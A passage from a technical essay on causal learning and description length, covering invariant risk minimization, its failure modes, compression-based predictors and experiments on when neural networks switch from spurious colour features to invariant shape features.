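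The second experiment uses five environments with ten observations each and a linear relation between normally distributed variables, where a single dataset can't reveal the direction. Three parameters describe each environment: the variance of X, the strength of its effect on Y and the variance of the noise. Across the five environments, the true model uses eight different values. The reverse model fits equally well, but calculating its parameters from the true ones gives 11 different values, two of which are almost equal. Using the code lengths from Proposition 23, with 15 places and a library of 24 parameters, eight values take about 65 bits and 11 take 70, so the description in the causal direction would be about 10 bits shorter after doubling.

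The shortest description used fewer values than the eight in the true model. Here too, merging values lengthens the encoded data only slightly. Using a noise variance of 20 everywhere, instead of 16 in three environments and 25 in two, adds less than one bit on average to the total code length of all 50 observations. With little data, a compressor thus finds a useful simplification of the mechanisms rather than the mechanisms themselves. The experiment used one set of true parameters and five random repetitions, which is enough to illustrate the trade-off but not to estimate how often the method would find the causal direction in other systems.

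### Unlimited data and the choice of machine

Liang and colleagues concede that the preference disappears with unlimited data. The bits for the data then outweigh those for the model, so the criterion becomes ordinary cross-entropy, and programs for the same distribution tie. More precisely, the difference in model length disappears only as a share of the total. In the coloured digits, the 43 bits grow slowly as images accumulate.

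The larger difficulty, which also affects the Mechanism Shift Score, is that with enough data even tiny differences between environments count as changes. Suppose the label disagrees with the shape in 25% of images in five environments and in 26% in the other five. With 1,000 images per environment, sharing one mechanism across all ten lengthens the code by about one bit, so a compressor would share it. With a million images per environment, sharing would add about 950 bits, while a second copy of the mechanism would take only about 20. If every mechanism differed a little in every environment, then with a large enough dataset the code would store all of them separately, and all three graphs in the table would need 5I numbers.

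They also concede that the preference depends on the choice of machine, because description lengths on their restricted machines, unlike on universal ones, can differ by more than a constant. They consider algorithmic causality useful when nobody knows which variables an intervention changed. They consider the ordinary theory of causal identification more convincing for scientists who have run randomized experiments on many variables.

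A machine that favours reuse may still not favour the causal direction. In the coloured digits, a program could store $P(Y)$ and $P(C|Y)$ and calculate $P(C)$ and $P(Y|C)$ from them by Bayes' rule. It could then encode the data with the reversed chain using 3 + 2I numbers and a few fixed instructions, which is only slightly longer than the causal description. By the definition of algorithmic causality, neither Y nor C would cause the other in this program, because it contains a mechanism in each direction. The machines in the two propositions exclude such programs by requiring every factor to have its own table or library entry, and the reversed chain is much longer only when its factors must be described separately in this way.

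## Describing all the data versus predicting one label

The postulate of independent mechanisms concerns the joint distribution of all the variables, and the codes discussed so far are joint codes, which describe every variable in a dataset. People usually train classifiers with cross-entropy, which measures the length of a label code, a code for only the labels given the inputs. The causal factorization may give the shortest joint code while the shortest label code relies on a feature that changes in the next environment.

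### The Markov blanket

A doctor who suspects an infection can ask about its causes, such as contact with a sick relative, and look for its effects, such as a fever. The doctor can also ask about other causes of the fever, such as a recent vaccination, which is unrelated to the infection but makes the fever weaker evidence of one. The Markov blanket of a variable Y consists of Y's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once these are known, no other variable gives any more information about Y. The best predictor of Y therefore needs only the variables in the blanket, and it generally uses all of them, including the effects.

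Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with one cause and one effect. The cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, Y is $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the effect $X_2$ is Y plus noise of variance 1. The best prediction from both is

$$\hat Y=\frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}X_1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}X_2$$

If $\sigma^2$ is 10, the best predictor that uses both the cause and the effect gives them weights of 0.09 and 0.91, and its average squared error is 0.91. Predicting from the cause alone gives an error of 10. But the two weights depend on the environment (at a variance of 20 they are 0.05 and 0.95), whereas the best weight when predicting from the cause alone is always 1. If someone sets $X_2$ to a million in a new environment, the predictor that uses both becomes useless, while predicting from the cause alone works as well as before.

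Effects are often spurious features because, as in the cities example, $P(Y|\text{effect})$ can change when any one of several mechanisms changes. Still, those changes may be small. Nastl and Hardt found that adding effects to the causal features improved accuracy even in new domains.

### Bits per label in the coloured digits

In the coloured digits, the shape causes the label and the label causes the colour. When we pool the two training environments, the colour disagrees with the label in 15% of images and the shape disagrees with it in 25%. The table shows how many bits per label each predictor takes when we fit it to the pooled data.

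| Predictor uses | Training environments, pooled | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shape | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| Colour | 0.610 | 2.49 |
| Shape and colour | 0.511 | 1.99 |

The two features are independent given the label, so we combine them by multiplying their odds. The shape favours one label by 3 to 1 and the colour by 17 to 3. When they agree, as they do on 67.5% of the images, the odds are 17 to 1 and the label takes 0.31 bits on average. When they disagree, the odds are 17 to 9 in favour of the colour and the label takes 0.93 bits. The weighted average is 0.511 bits per label. The combined predictor's best guess is still always the label that the colour suggests, so it is right exactly as often as a predictor that uses colour alone.

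Now suppose that we also count the description length of the model, with any weight we like. Colour is simpler to extract than digit shape, and it also predicts the label better, so the colour rule beats the shape rule on both terms of the sum. A small weight gives a predictor that uses both features, a larger weight gives colour alone, and a very large one gives no features at all. Shape alone never gives the shortest label code. (How much data it takes before adding the shape becomes worthwhile is a separate question.)

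Predicting the label from colour gives a shorter code than predicting it from shape, even if the code has to store the changing relation $P(Y|C)$ separately for each environment. With 1,000 images in each training environment, storing $P(Y|C)$ separately takes two more numbers than storing $P(Y|S)$ once, or about 10 bits, but the labels take about 430 fewer bits given the colour. Reusing a mechanism saves too little to matter when a changing feature predicts the label better within each environment.

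The environment itself belongs to the label's Markov blanket, since it is the colour's other cause. Knowing it reduces the code from 0.511 to 0.499 bits per label. Marty and colleagues write the best predictor in this form:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_e p(y\mid x,e)\,p(e\mid x)$$

The predictor infers the environment e from the image, for instance from a watermark, and then applies that environment's rule. This works only if the test image comes from one of the training environments.

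### What the joint code adds

A joint code must also encode the colour. If we treat the shape as a single bit (low digit or high), the pooled data take the following number of bits per image.

| Order of encoding | First variable | Second, given the first | Third, given the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, label, colour | 1.000 | 0.811 | 0.610 | 2.421 |
| Colour, label, shape | 1.000 | 0.610 | 0.811 | 2.421 |

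Predicting the label from the colour instead of the shape saves 0.2 bits on the label, but describing the shape then takes 0.2 bits more than describing the colour would have. The two factorizations therefore need the same number of bits for the data, so the one with the shorter model gives the shorter total description. With only two environments, the causal factorization needs one number fewer than the reverse. This saves 4 or 5 bits if each environment has 1,000 images, and nothing if low and high digits are equally common.

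The joint code can favour the causal factorization, but only slightly, whereas the label code favours colour by about 400 bits on the same 2,000 images. A learner that only approximately minimized the joint code could easily miss the causal factorization's small advantage.

Finding the causal factorization doesn't by itself produce a robust classifier, either. To classify an image, we would combine $P(Y|S)$ and $P(C|Y)$ by Bayes' rule, which gives the same predictor, with 0.511 bits per label and the same errors in the test environment. The joint model's advantage is that it stores one copy of $P(Y|S)$ and a separate $P(C|Y)$ for each environment. Someone who expects a new environment can see which factor has been changing and leave it out. A model of $P(Y|S,C)$ fitted to the pooled labels merges the two factors, so there is no separate factor to leave out. Generative classifiers, which also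 model the inputs, keep the factors partly separate.

### Which conditional stays the same

Whether a label code goes wrong depends on how the input and the label are causally related.

| Causal structure | What changes between environments | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Input → label | $P(\text{input})$ | $P(\text{label}\mid\text{input})$ |
| Label → input | $P(\text{label})$, or the mechanism of some features | $P(\text{feature}\mid\text{label})$ for the other features |
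| A hidden cause affects the label and one feature | The hidden cause's effect on that feature | The average label given its observed causes |

If the input causes the label and only the distribution of inputs changes, the conditional distribution that a classifier estimates stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* proves that in this case ordinary training and invariance-based training reach the same solution and need similar amounts of data.

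If the label causes the input, the mechanism runs in the opposite direction to the prediction. Suppose a tumour leaves a visible spot on 80% of X-rays, and 20% of healthy patients have a similar spot. In a hospital where 10% of patients have tumours, a patient with a spot has a 31% chance of having a tumour. In a hospital where half of patients have tumours, the chance is 80%. $P(\text{spot}|\text{tumour})$ is the same in both hospitals, so a doctor who knows the local rate of tumours can correct the prediction with Bayes' rule. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) argues from the independence of mechanisms that we should expect $P(Y|X)$ to be invariant only if X is the cause. According to *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), many machine learning classifiers predict a cause from its effects.

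Suppose the animal's shape determines the label in a set of photographs, apart from some errors, and a hidden variable influences both the errors and the background. The background then helps predict the label without being its cause or its effect. The average label for a given shape stays the same if the hidden variable is unrelated to the shape. If the hidden variable also affects the observed cause, as gender affected who took the drug, then even $P(\text{label}|\text{cause})$ changes when the hidden variable's distribution does. For the linear and polynomial models that *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* studies, ordinary training relies on the background even with unlimited data, and it also relies on effects of the label.

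The causal structure also determines whether a label code loses anything by ignoring the distribution of inputs. Jin and colleagues found that, in language tasks, unlabelled inputs helped mainly when the label caused the input. This confirmed a prediction that *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) had supported with results from three earlier studies.

### Searching for invariant predictors

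Several training methods replace the missing joint code with a constraint. They train on data from several environments and keep only predictors that work the same way in all of them.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from a list of candidate variables. For every subset S of them, they test whether Y depends on the variables in S in the same way in all environments, with the same distribution of errors. Their estimate of the causes is the set of variables that appear in every subset that passes:

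$$\hat S=\bigcap_{S\ \text{passes}}S$$

If the mechanism for Y is the same in every environment and no hidden common cause interferes, the set of all direct causes passes tests at the 5% level with a probability of at least 95%. When it passes, the estimate contains no false causes. The environments can differ in any other way, and nobody needs to know which variables changed. In data on yeast genes, for example, the activity of one gene varied more in experiments that switched off other genes than in ordinary cells, so the empty subset failed. Given the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer significant.

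The method is cautious because it selects only variables that appear in every subset that passes. In the coloured digits, both labels are equally common in every environment, so the empty subset passes. Shape alone also passes, while colour alone and the pair of shape and colour fail. Since the empty subset contains no variables, the method identifies no cause. It would identify shape if the mix of digits also changed between environments. The number of subsets doubles with each added variable, so 20 candidates require about a million tests. Individual pixels are also not sensible candidates.

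Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimization for inputs such as images. A network computes a representation $\Phi$ of the input and a classifier w predicts the label from it. The objective is to minimize the total error $R^e$ over the environments e, provided that the same w is the best classifier for the representation in each one:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every } e$$

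A representation that contains the colour violates the constraint, because the best classifier trusts the colour more in the environment where it is more reliable. The constraint is hard to enforce exactly, so the practical version, IRMv1, turns it into a penalty:

$$\min_\Phi\sum_e\Big(R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the network's output and w is a number that multiplies it. The penalty is zero if no rescaling of the output would reduce the error in any environment. On the coloured digits, IRMv1 reached 66.9% accuracy in the test environment, against 17.1% for ordinary training. On the training images it reached 70.8%, against 87.4% for ordinary training. The method therefore needs a longer code for the training labels, but it relies on a relation that doesn't change between environments.

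### How invariant risk minimization fails

Checking whether one rescaling helps is a much weaker test than checking the whole classifier. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* changes the coloured digits example so that the shape disagrees with the label in 10% of cases, and the colour disagrees in 20% of cases in one training environment and 25% in the other. The labels are −1 and 1, and a predictor can output anything in between. An invariant predictor outputs 0.8 in favour of the label the shape suggests. Ordinary training gives 0.94 in favour of that label when the colour agrees with the shape and 0.45 when it doesn't. The version of invariant risk minimization that only checks rescaling gives 0.96 and 0.29, so it relies on the colour even more than ordinary training does. When the colour disagrees with the label in 90% of test cases, the error is 0.18 for the invariant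 predictor, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the rescaling version. This failure can persist even with infinitely many environments.

The exact constraint can also fail if there are too few environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model in which the label determines the average of some invariant features and of $d_e$ environmental features, whose relation to the label varies between environments. Given unlimited data from each environment and a linear mixture of features, the method finds the best invariant predictor if there are more than $d_e$ environments, but uses environmental features if there are $d_e$ or fewer.

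For example, suppose the label y is −1 or 1, and two background features have averages 2y and y in one environment, and y and 2y in another, each with independent noise of variance 1. Neither feature is invariant, but their sum has average 3y and variance 2 in both environments, so it passes the invariance test. The sum predicts the label correctly about 98% of the time, whereas a truly invariant feature with average y and variance 1 is right about 84% of the time. In a third environment, where the averages are −2y and −y, the sum is wrong about 98% of the time. Images have many more background features like these than there are environments available for training.

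Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, for nonlinear representations, some predictors behave almost exactly like the best invariant predictor near the training data and like an ordinarily trained one everywhere else. These predictors nearly satisfy the penalized objective, but their accuracy is almost zero when the environmental correlations are reversed.

### Adding compression to invariance

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study when compressing the representation helps. An information bottleneck keeps as little information about the input as possible while still predicting the label. They minimize the entropy of the representation, not the length of the program that computes it. Whether a digit is low or high and whether it is red or green each take one bit to represent, but recognizing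 digits requires a much longer program than recognizing colors.

Their result depends on whether the invariant features contain everything that the input reveals about the label. Suppose they do: the label equals an invariant bit, and a spurious bit matches that bit 90% of the time. Many classifiers that give the spurious bit some weight still make no training errors. They are equally good in every training environment, so the invariance constraint rules none of them out. A representation with both bits has an entropy of 1.47 bits, while the invariant bit alone has an entropy of 1 bit. Choosing the lowest-entropy representation that still allows perfect prediction therefore leaves only the invariant bit.

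In the opposite case, the label is the XOR of two invariant bits (1 if exactly one of them is 1), flipped at random with a fixed probability. A spurious bit copies the resulting label with an error rate lower than that probability. The invariant features have an entropy of 2 bits, while the spurious bit has an entropy of 1 bit and predicts the label better. Compression alone therefore favours the spurious bit, and only the invariance constraint can exclude it. The original coloured digits belong to this case, because the colour follows the label after the random flips and so contains information about the flips that the shape lacks.

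Ahuja and colleagues prove the first result for linear classification. The invariant features must separate the classes by a margin, apart from random label noise. The values they take in new environments must have occurred in training, since otherwise many class boundaries fit the training data equally well and no algorithm is guaranteed to find the right one. The spurious features must be a linear function of the invariant ones plus independent noise. Relying on the spurious features then adds noise to the output without improving the prediction, so minimizing entropy removes that reliance.

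In practice, the objective includes the variance of the network's output as a stand-in for entropy. The table gives the accuracies in the test environments. In the second version of the coloured digits, the shape contains all the information about the label, and the colour is related to the label only because of how the images were selected.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | With compression | With invariance penalty | With both |
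|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, original | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Coloured digits, selected | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Terra Incognita (animal photographs) | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO (photographs of objects) | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

The results on both versions of the digits fit the theory well. On the original version, compression alone is only as accurate as guessing, which is still better than following the colour. The combination is the safest choice for the digits, but it does worse than compression alone on both sets of photographs. It was also unreliable on a simulated task of telling cows from camels, where its error rate was zero with three environments and 43% with six, while compression alone had an error rate of at most 2%. Nobody can tell in advance from the label code which of the two cases a dataset belongs to, because that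 depends on whether the spurious features contain information about the label's noise.

### Over-invariance

A constraint strong enough to exclude spurious features may also exclude useful ones. *DivIL* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls this over-invariance, defined as relying on a subset of the invariant features that predicts the training labels as well as the full set does but predicts differently in the test environment. For example, if hooves were enough to identify every cow in the training photographs, a network could ignore the horns and fail on cows whose hooves are hidden by long grass. The shortest code for the labels would also leave out the horns, since describing them would save no bits on the training labels. A joint code for the images and labels would have to describe both hooves and horns.

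Their simulation has eight invariant features with four different noise levels and eight spurious ones. They trained a small network with IRMv1 and with VREx, a method that penalizes differences in error between environments. To estimate how much the network used a group of features, they set all the others to zero and measured the size of the resulting representation. Some groups of invariant features had much less influence than others. This is weak evidence of over-invariance, because even an ideal classifier should give less weight to noisier features. If two features have equal averages, one with a standard deviation of 5 should get 1/2,500 of the weight of one with a standard deviation of 0.1.

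Better evidence comes from adding a contrastive learning term to encourage the network to keep more varied features. The term trains the network to represent altered copies of the same example alike. Wang and colleagues report that this improved several invariance-based methods across 12 datasets of images, text and graphs. The improvement may also come from the altered copies themselves, which can help a network generalize even when nothing has suppressed its invariant features.

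## When the shortest label predictor uses the invariant feature

In the coloured digits, colour gives a shorter label code than shape because one colour rule works in both training environments and predicts the label better. Suppose instead there were 200 environments, and red went with label 1 in half of them and label 0 in the other half. A single colour rule would then be useless, and a colour rule that worked everywhere would need an entry for each environment, while the shape rule would still need only one. The invariant feature, shape, can then give the shortest label code, though only for some amounts of data.

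### Model bits and label bits

Marty and colleagues assume that training a network on N labelled examples has the same result as choosing the model p that minimizes

$$L(p)+N\cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is again the length of the model in bits and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that p needs compared with the best possible predictor. Only the second term grows with N, so short models win on small datasets and accurate ones on large datasets.

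Consider three candidates. A shortcut rule applies one colour rule everywhere. A shape rule ignores colour. An environment-specific rule infers the environment from the image and applies that environment's colour rule. If the three are progressively longer and progressively more accurate, setting their totals equal in pairs gives two sample sizes:

$$N_{\min}=\frac{L_{\text{shape}}-L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}}-D_{\text{shape}}}\qquad N_{\max}=\frac{L_{\text{env}}-L_{\text{shape}}}{D_{\text{shape}}-D_{\text{env}}}$$

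The shape rule gives the shortest description when $N$ is between $N_{\min}$ and $N_{\max}$. If $N_{\min}$ is larger than $N_{\max}$, the shape rule is never the shortest, and the shortest description switches directly from the shortcut to the environment-specific rule as $N$ grows. The shape rule is also never the shortest if the shortcut is both shorter and more accurate, as in the original coloured digits. If the rest of the image adds no information about the label beyond the shape, $N_{\max}$ is infinite.

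### An illustration with 200 environments

The numbers here are invented. The shape rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and leaves 0.811 bits per label to encode, because the shape disagrees with the label in 25% of images. The environment-specific colour rule takes 20 bits per environment, enough to recognize the environment and record which label each colour indicates there. It leaves 0.469 bits per label, because the colour breaks its local rule in 10% of images. Using no rule takes 0 bits and leaves 1 bit per label. A rule that combines the shape with the local colour rule takes 1,000 bits more than the colour rule and leaves 0.399 bits per label. The table gives the total bits for 200 environments, with the smallest total in each row in bold.

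| Labels | No rule | Shape | Colour, per environment | Shape and colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | **2,000** | 2,623 | 4,938 | 5,798 |
| 7,000 | 7,000 | **6,679** | 7,283 | 7,793 |
| 12,000 | 12,000 | 10,735 | **9,628** | 9,788 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 17,226 | 13,380 | **12,980** |

The shape rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and saves 0.189 bits per label compared with no rule, so it shortens the total description after about 5,300 labels. The colour rule takes 3,000 bits more to describe but saves a further 0.342 bits per label, so its total description becomes shorter than the shape rule's after about 8,760 labels.

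With fewer than 141 environments, the shape rule never gives the shortest code. The colour rule saves 0.531 bits per label compared with no rule, so each 20-bit entry saves as many bits as it takes up after about 38 labels from its environment. The shape rule needs 5,300 labels in total to make up for its length. With 100 environments, the colour rule needs only 3,800, so it becomes worthwhile first, and it stays ahead because it is also more accurate. With 141 environments, the colour rule needs just over 5,300 labels, and the shape rule becomes worthwhile slightly earlier.

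More environments therefore widen the window in which the shape rule is the shortest. With 1,000 environments, it runs from 5,300 labels to about 48,500, after which the combined rule is shorter. If a dataset grows by adding new environments with 25 images each, the colour entries never save more bits than they take to encode, so the shape rule remains the shortest once there are about 212 environments. Collecting more images from the same 200 environments eventually makes the combined rule the shortest.

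### What moves the two limits

| Change | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| The shape rule takes more bits | Rises | Falls |
| The shape predicts the label less well | Rises | Falls |
| One colour rule for all environments predicts better | Rises | Unchanged |
| The environment-specific rule takes more bits | Unchanged | Rises |
| The environment-specific rule predicts better | Unchanged | Falls |

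Making the shape rule shorter or more accurate widens the window at both ends. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large and varied dataset, shortens the description of the invariant rule. Pretraining may also shorten the description of how to recognize environments, which could lower the upper limit too.

The diversity of environments matters as well as their number. In the illustration, red meant label 1 in exactly half of the environments, so no single colour rule helped. Suppose instead that red means label 1 in 60% of them and that a single colour rule takes 20 bits. This rule leaves 0.981 bits per label, and the shape rule overtakes it at about 5,760 labels instead of 5,300. If red means label 1 in 80% of environments, the colour rule leaves 0.827 bits per label, nearly as few as the shape rule. The shape rule would then need about 63,000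 labels to overtake it. With 200 environments, the environment-specific rule overtakes the colour rule at about 11,100 labels, so the shape rule is never the shortest.

### Measuring the length of a trained network

Testing the theory requires a value for $L(p)$, but the number you get by listing a network's weights is too large to be useful. A million 32-bit weights take up 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as the labels for the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes.

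Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, avoid listing the weights by using a prequential code, as Jin and colleagues later did for translations. The sender and the receiver both have the images and agree on an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed. After each block of labels, both retrain the network on all the labels sent so far. The receiver therefore ends up with the same network as the sender without being sent any weights.

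On MNIST, the best network encoded the 60,000 labels in 4,100 bits, compared with 199,000 bits for guessing. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 45,300 and 166,000. Savings this large are possible only if the images carry information about the labels. A network can memorize random labels, but Blier and Ollivier show by a counting argument that any given code has less than a one in a thousand chance of saving more than 11 bits on them.

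The prequential length covers both the model and the labels. Blier and Ollivier interpret the difference between the prequential length and the length under the final network as the information that the trained weights contain about the data. In the earlier example of ten coin tosses with nine heads, the prequential code used 6.8 bits and a code based on the best-fitting coin would use 4.7, so about 2.1 bits describe the coin.

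Marty and colleagues estimate $L(p)$ in this way. They train a new network at each of a series of growing dataset sizes, plot its loss on unseen images, and measure the area between this learning curve and its final level:

$$L(p_N)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\ell_i-\ell_N\big)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the number of bits per label that the network needs after training on about i examples. By this measure, a model has a short description if a network learns it from few examples.

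Some of the area may come from poor training rather than from the final model. Large networks often overfit their first few examples and then predict worse than guessing. On CIFAR-10, one of Blier and Ollivier's networks predicted new labels better than guessing after 1,000 images, but it needed 5,000 to make up for its earlier losses. The same architecture gave a shorter code when they added image augmentation and a technique that stabilizes training. The estimated length therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the network.

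### The experiment with watermarks

Marty and colleagues used the EMNIST digits, a larger relative of MNIST with 280,000 images, and had networks classify whether a digit was at least 5. Each image came from one of two environments. In one, red meant label 1 and green meant label 0, and in the other the colours were reversed. Some versions of the dataset also had a watermark of 32 black or white pixels in the rightmost column, drawn from a separate bank of patterns for each environment. The watermark alone doesn't predict the label, but it identifies the environment, which together with the colour determines the label exactly.

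To get a learning curve for one feature, they shuffled all the others, so that a network could learn only that one. They then calculated which feature gave the shortest total description at each dataset size. They included partly trained networks as candidates, since a network that has learned only the rough outlines of digits has a shorter description than one that recognizes them accurately. They also trained ordinary networks on the unshuffled images and measured how much accuracy fell when they shuffled one feature at test time. The observed switch is the dataset size at which shuffling a different feature starts to cause the largest drop in accuracy.

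In scenario A, 75% of the images came from one environment, so a single colour rule was right 75% of the time. Shape determined the label perfectly, and there were no watermarks. As the theory predicts, the networks relied on colour when they had few images and on shape when they had many.

In scenario B, the two environments were equally common, so a single colour rule was useless for predicting the label. The shape predicted the label correctly 85% of the time, and each environment had 50 watermarks. The networks relied on the shape most when the dataset was of intermediate size. With more images, they relied on the watermarks and colours instead.

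Marty and colleagues repeated this with different amounts of noise and different numbers of watermarks. Across these runs, the predicted and observed switches had a correlation of 0.976. The switch to the shape came earlier when the colour was less reliable, and the switch away from the shape came earlier when the shape was less reliable. Larger banks of watermarks delayed the second switch. According to one caption in the paper, greater complexity brings the switch forward, but this contradicts the main text and the formula for $N_{\max}$. The released code confirms that these runs varied the size of the watermark bank.

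Neither scenario tests both limits against competing features. Scenario A has no environment-specific rule that could replace the shape, and because Scenario B has no useful shortcut, the shape only has to beat guessing and memorization. A dataset with a useful shortcut, an invariant feature and a recognizable set of environments would be a harder test, and real datasets probably look more like that.

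### How much of the agreement is built in

The predictions come from the learning curves of the same kind of network whose behaviour they are meant to predict. An idealized case shows how much this matters. Suppose that a network which can use only the shape guesses until it has seen $n_s$ images and from then on needs $\ell_s$ bits per label. The area under its learning curve is $n_s(1-\ell_s)$ bits. The theory then predicts that the shape rule overtakes guessing at

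$$N=\frac{n_s(1-\ell_s)}{1-\ell_s}=n_s$$

which is just the number of images the network needed to learn the shape. In the illustration, a rule that takes 1,000 bits and saves 0.189 bits per label corresponds to a network that guesses for its first 5,300 labels.

The theory says more when two features compete. If the colour rule takes almost no bits and leaves $\ell_c$ bits per label, the predicted switch from colour to shape is at

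$$N\approx n_s\,\frac{1-\ell_s}{\ell_c-\ell_s}$$

In scenario A, $\ell_s$ is about 0 and $\ell_c$ is 0.811, so the switch should come at 1.23 times $n_s$. This would be hard to distinguish from the simpler claim that a network uses the shape once it has enough images to learn it. If the colour rule is right 90% of the time, the multiple is 2.1, and if it is right 98% of the time, it is 7.1. These larger multiples are substantive predictions, because the separate learning curves don't imply that a network already using colour will ignore a shape rule it could learn. Real learning curves fall gradually, so the exact multiples will differ.

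For the watermarks, the agreement between the predicted and observed switches is due more to the method. In the same idealized case, the predicted switch in scenario B is about 1.6 times the number of images needed to learn the watermarks and colours, minus 0.6 times the number needed to learn the shape. Larger banks take longer to learn, so the prediction rises with bank size almost automatically. But bank size is also a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on any network. With one watermark per environment, a single pixel where the two patterns differ is enough to tell the environments apart, whereas with 50 per environment, the patterns would take 3,200 bits to write out. That networks switch later when the banks are larger is therefore good evidence that complexity delays the use of a feature, though the close numerical match is weaker evidence.

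A high correlation also doesn't show that the predictions are accurate, because it would be just as high if every switch came at twice the predicted size. However, Marty and colleagues report that most points lie close to the line of equality. No independent replication appears to have been published by October 2026.

### Whether the area measures model length

Like Marty and colleagues, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) measure the excess bits of a prequential code. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, they define nearly the same quantity, the prequential length minus the bits the final model would need for the same number of new labels. Their definition specifies the training algorithm and the starting weights. They use it to distinguish fine-tuning that brings out an ability a language model already has from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. The same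 task can thus take few bits for one model and many for another, so its length depends on the model as well as the task.

They prove that the excess is non-negative on average if no training step is expected to increase the loss on new data. Training far past the best stopping point can break this condition. The excess can then be negative, which makes no sense for a model length.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out that the usual interpretation is only heuristic, because every bit of a prequential code encodes a label and none encodes a weight. They prove a version of it. Let θ be the weights that training produces from inputs x and labels y, let $R$ be the prequential length minus the length of the training labels under the final network, and suppose that training has no randomness. Then, on average,

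$$\mathbb{E}[R]\ \ge\ H(\theta\mid x)+\mathrm{KL}\big(P\,\|\,Q\big)$$

The entropy $H(\theta|x)$ is the average number of bits needed to state the final weights, using a code suited to the weights this training procedure tends to produce. The second term measures how far the prequential predictions Q fall short of the true label probabilities P, so a network that learns slowly can have a large excess even if its final weights have a short description. The proof also requires the final network to give the training labels a high enough probability. This condition fails if the network underfits, and strong memorization can break it too.

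The theorem doesn't directly cover the estimates for the digits, because Yang and colleagues subtract the loss on the training labels, while Marty and colleagues use the loss on unseen images. If a network memorizes 1,000 random yes-or-no labels, its final loss on them is near zero, so the excess as Yang and colleagues define it is around 1,000 bits. The network can only guess new labels, and Donoway and colleagues find that the excess they measure is close to zero for random labels. In scenario B, where 15% of the labels don't match the digit, the two definitions could therefore give quite different lengths for a network that has memorized its training images.

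Yang and colleagues also tested whether their excess predicts how much worse a network does on new images than on its training images. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.92. Three of the 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, had a negative excess, and all three had learned so little that they classified under 25% of their training images correctly. These results support the excess as a measure of how much a network has fitted to its data, but the experiments involved no change of environment and no competing features.

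### Other evidence on feature choice

Other experiments also suggest that networks don't always use the most predictive feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes work by Hermann and Lampinen in which networks were trained on images with two equally predictive features. The networks usually relied more on the feature that was easier to read off the untrained network with a linear rule. Sometimes they relied on a less predictive feature that was linearly related to the label over a more predictive one that was nonlinearly related to it. Both findings fit the compression theory, but they also fit a simpler account in which networks use whatever is easiest to extract at the start, regardless of the size of the dataset.

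*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) similarly uses description length to compare spurious and intended features in the language model GPT-2. It measures how many bits a small classifier needs to learn each feature from the model's internal activations. Over ten tasks, the spurious feature took between 0.19 and 5.64 times as many bits as the intended one, so the spurious feature was not always simpler.

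The compression theory's most distinctive claim is that more data makes networks more likely to use complex features. Marty and colleagues tested it only on small multilayer perceptrons (plain networks, here with two hidden layers of 256 units), because each point on a learning curve requires training another network. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compares such networks with Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, controlling each feature's difficulty and reliability separately. Each feature is a string of d bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones in a hidden half of the string is odd or even. Longer strings are harder to learn, and random label flips make a feature less predictive.

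The perceptrons behaved much as the compression theory predicts, improving steadily on complex features as they got more data. The Transformers coped better with noise but struggled to learn complex, highly predictive features, even with large datasets. With a fixed number of training steps, giving a Transformer more distinct examples could lower its accuracy. In one comparison, a Transformer twice as wide, trained on 30 times as many examples for twice as many steps, did worse than the smaller version.

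In the formula, a larger N can only favour more accurate rules, so it can't produce this reversal. Paren attributes the reversal to slower optimization, since accuracy on the training examples was also low. The effect shrank but did not disappear when he gave larger datasets proportionally more steps, so that each example appeared about 320 times on average. This doesn't refute the result on the digits, where training continued until the loss stopped improving. But few large models train to that point on all their data, so the number of examples alone may not predict which features they use. Paren's Transformers also had different learning rates from the perceptrons and about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting, so architecture may not be the only cause of the difference.

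### Rules that mix features

In the theory, each candidate predictor uses a separate set of features, so the predicted choice switches abruptly from one to another. Marty and colleagues found that real networks shift gradually and may use both sets of features near a switch. They call the restriction to separate features the main limitation of their framework.

Mixed rules matter most where the invariant feature is useful but is never the best predictor on its own. In the original coloured digits, adding the shape to the colour saves about 0.1 bits per label. If the shape rule takes 1,000 bits, including it shortens the total description after about 10,000 labels. A network with more data than that should learn to recognise the digits, but its best guess would still follow the colour.

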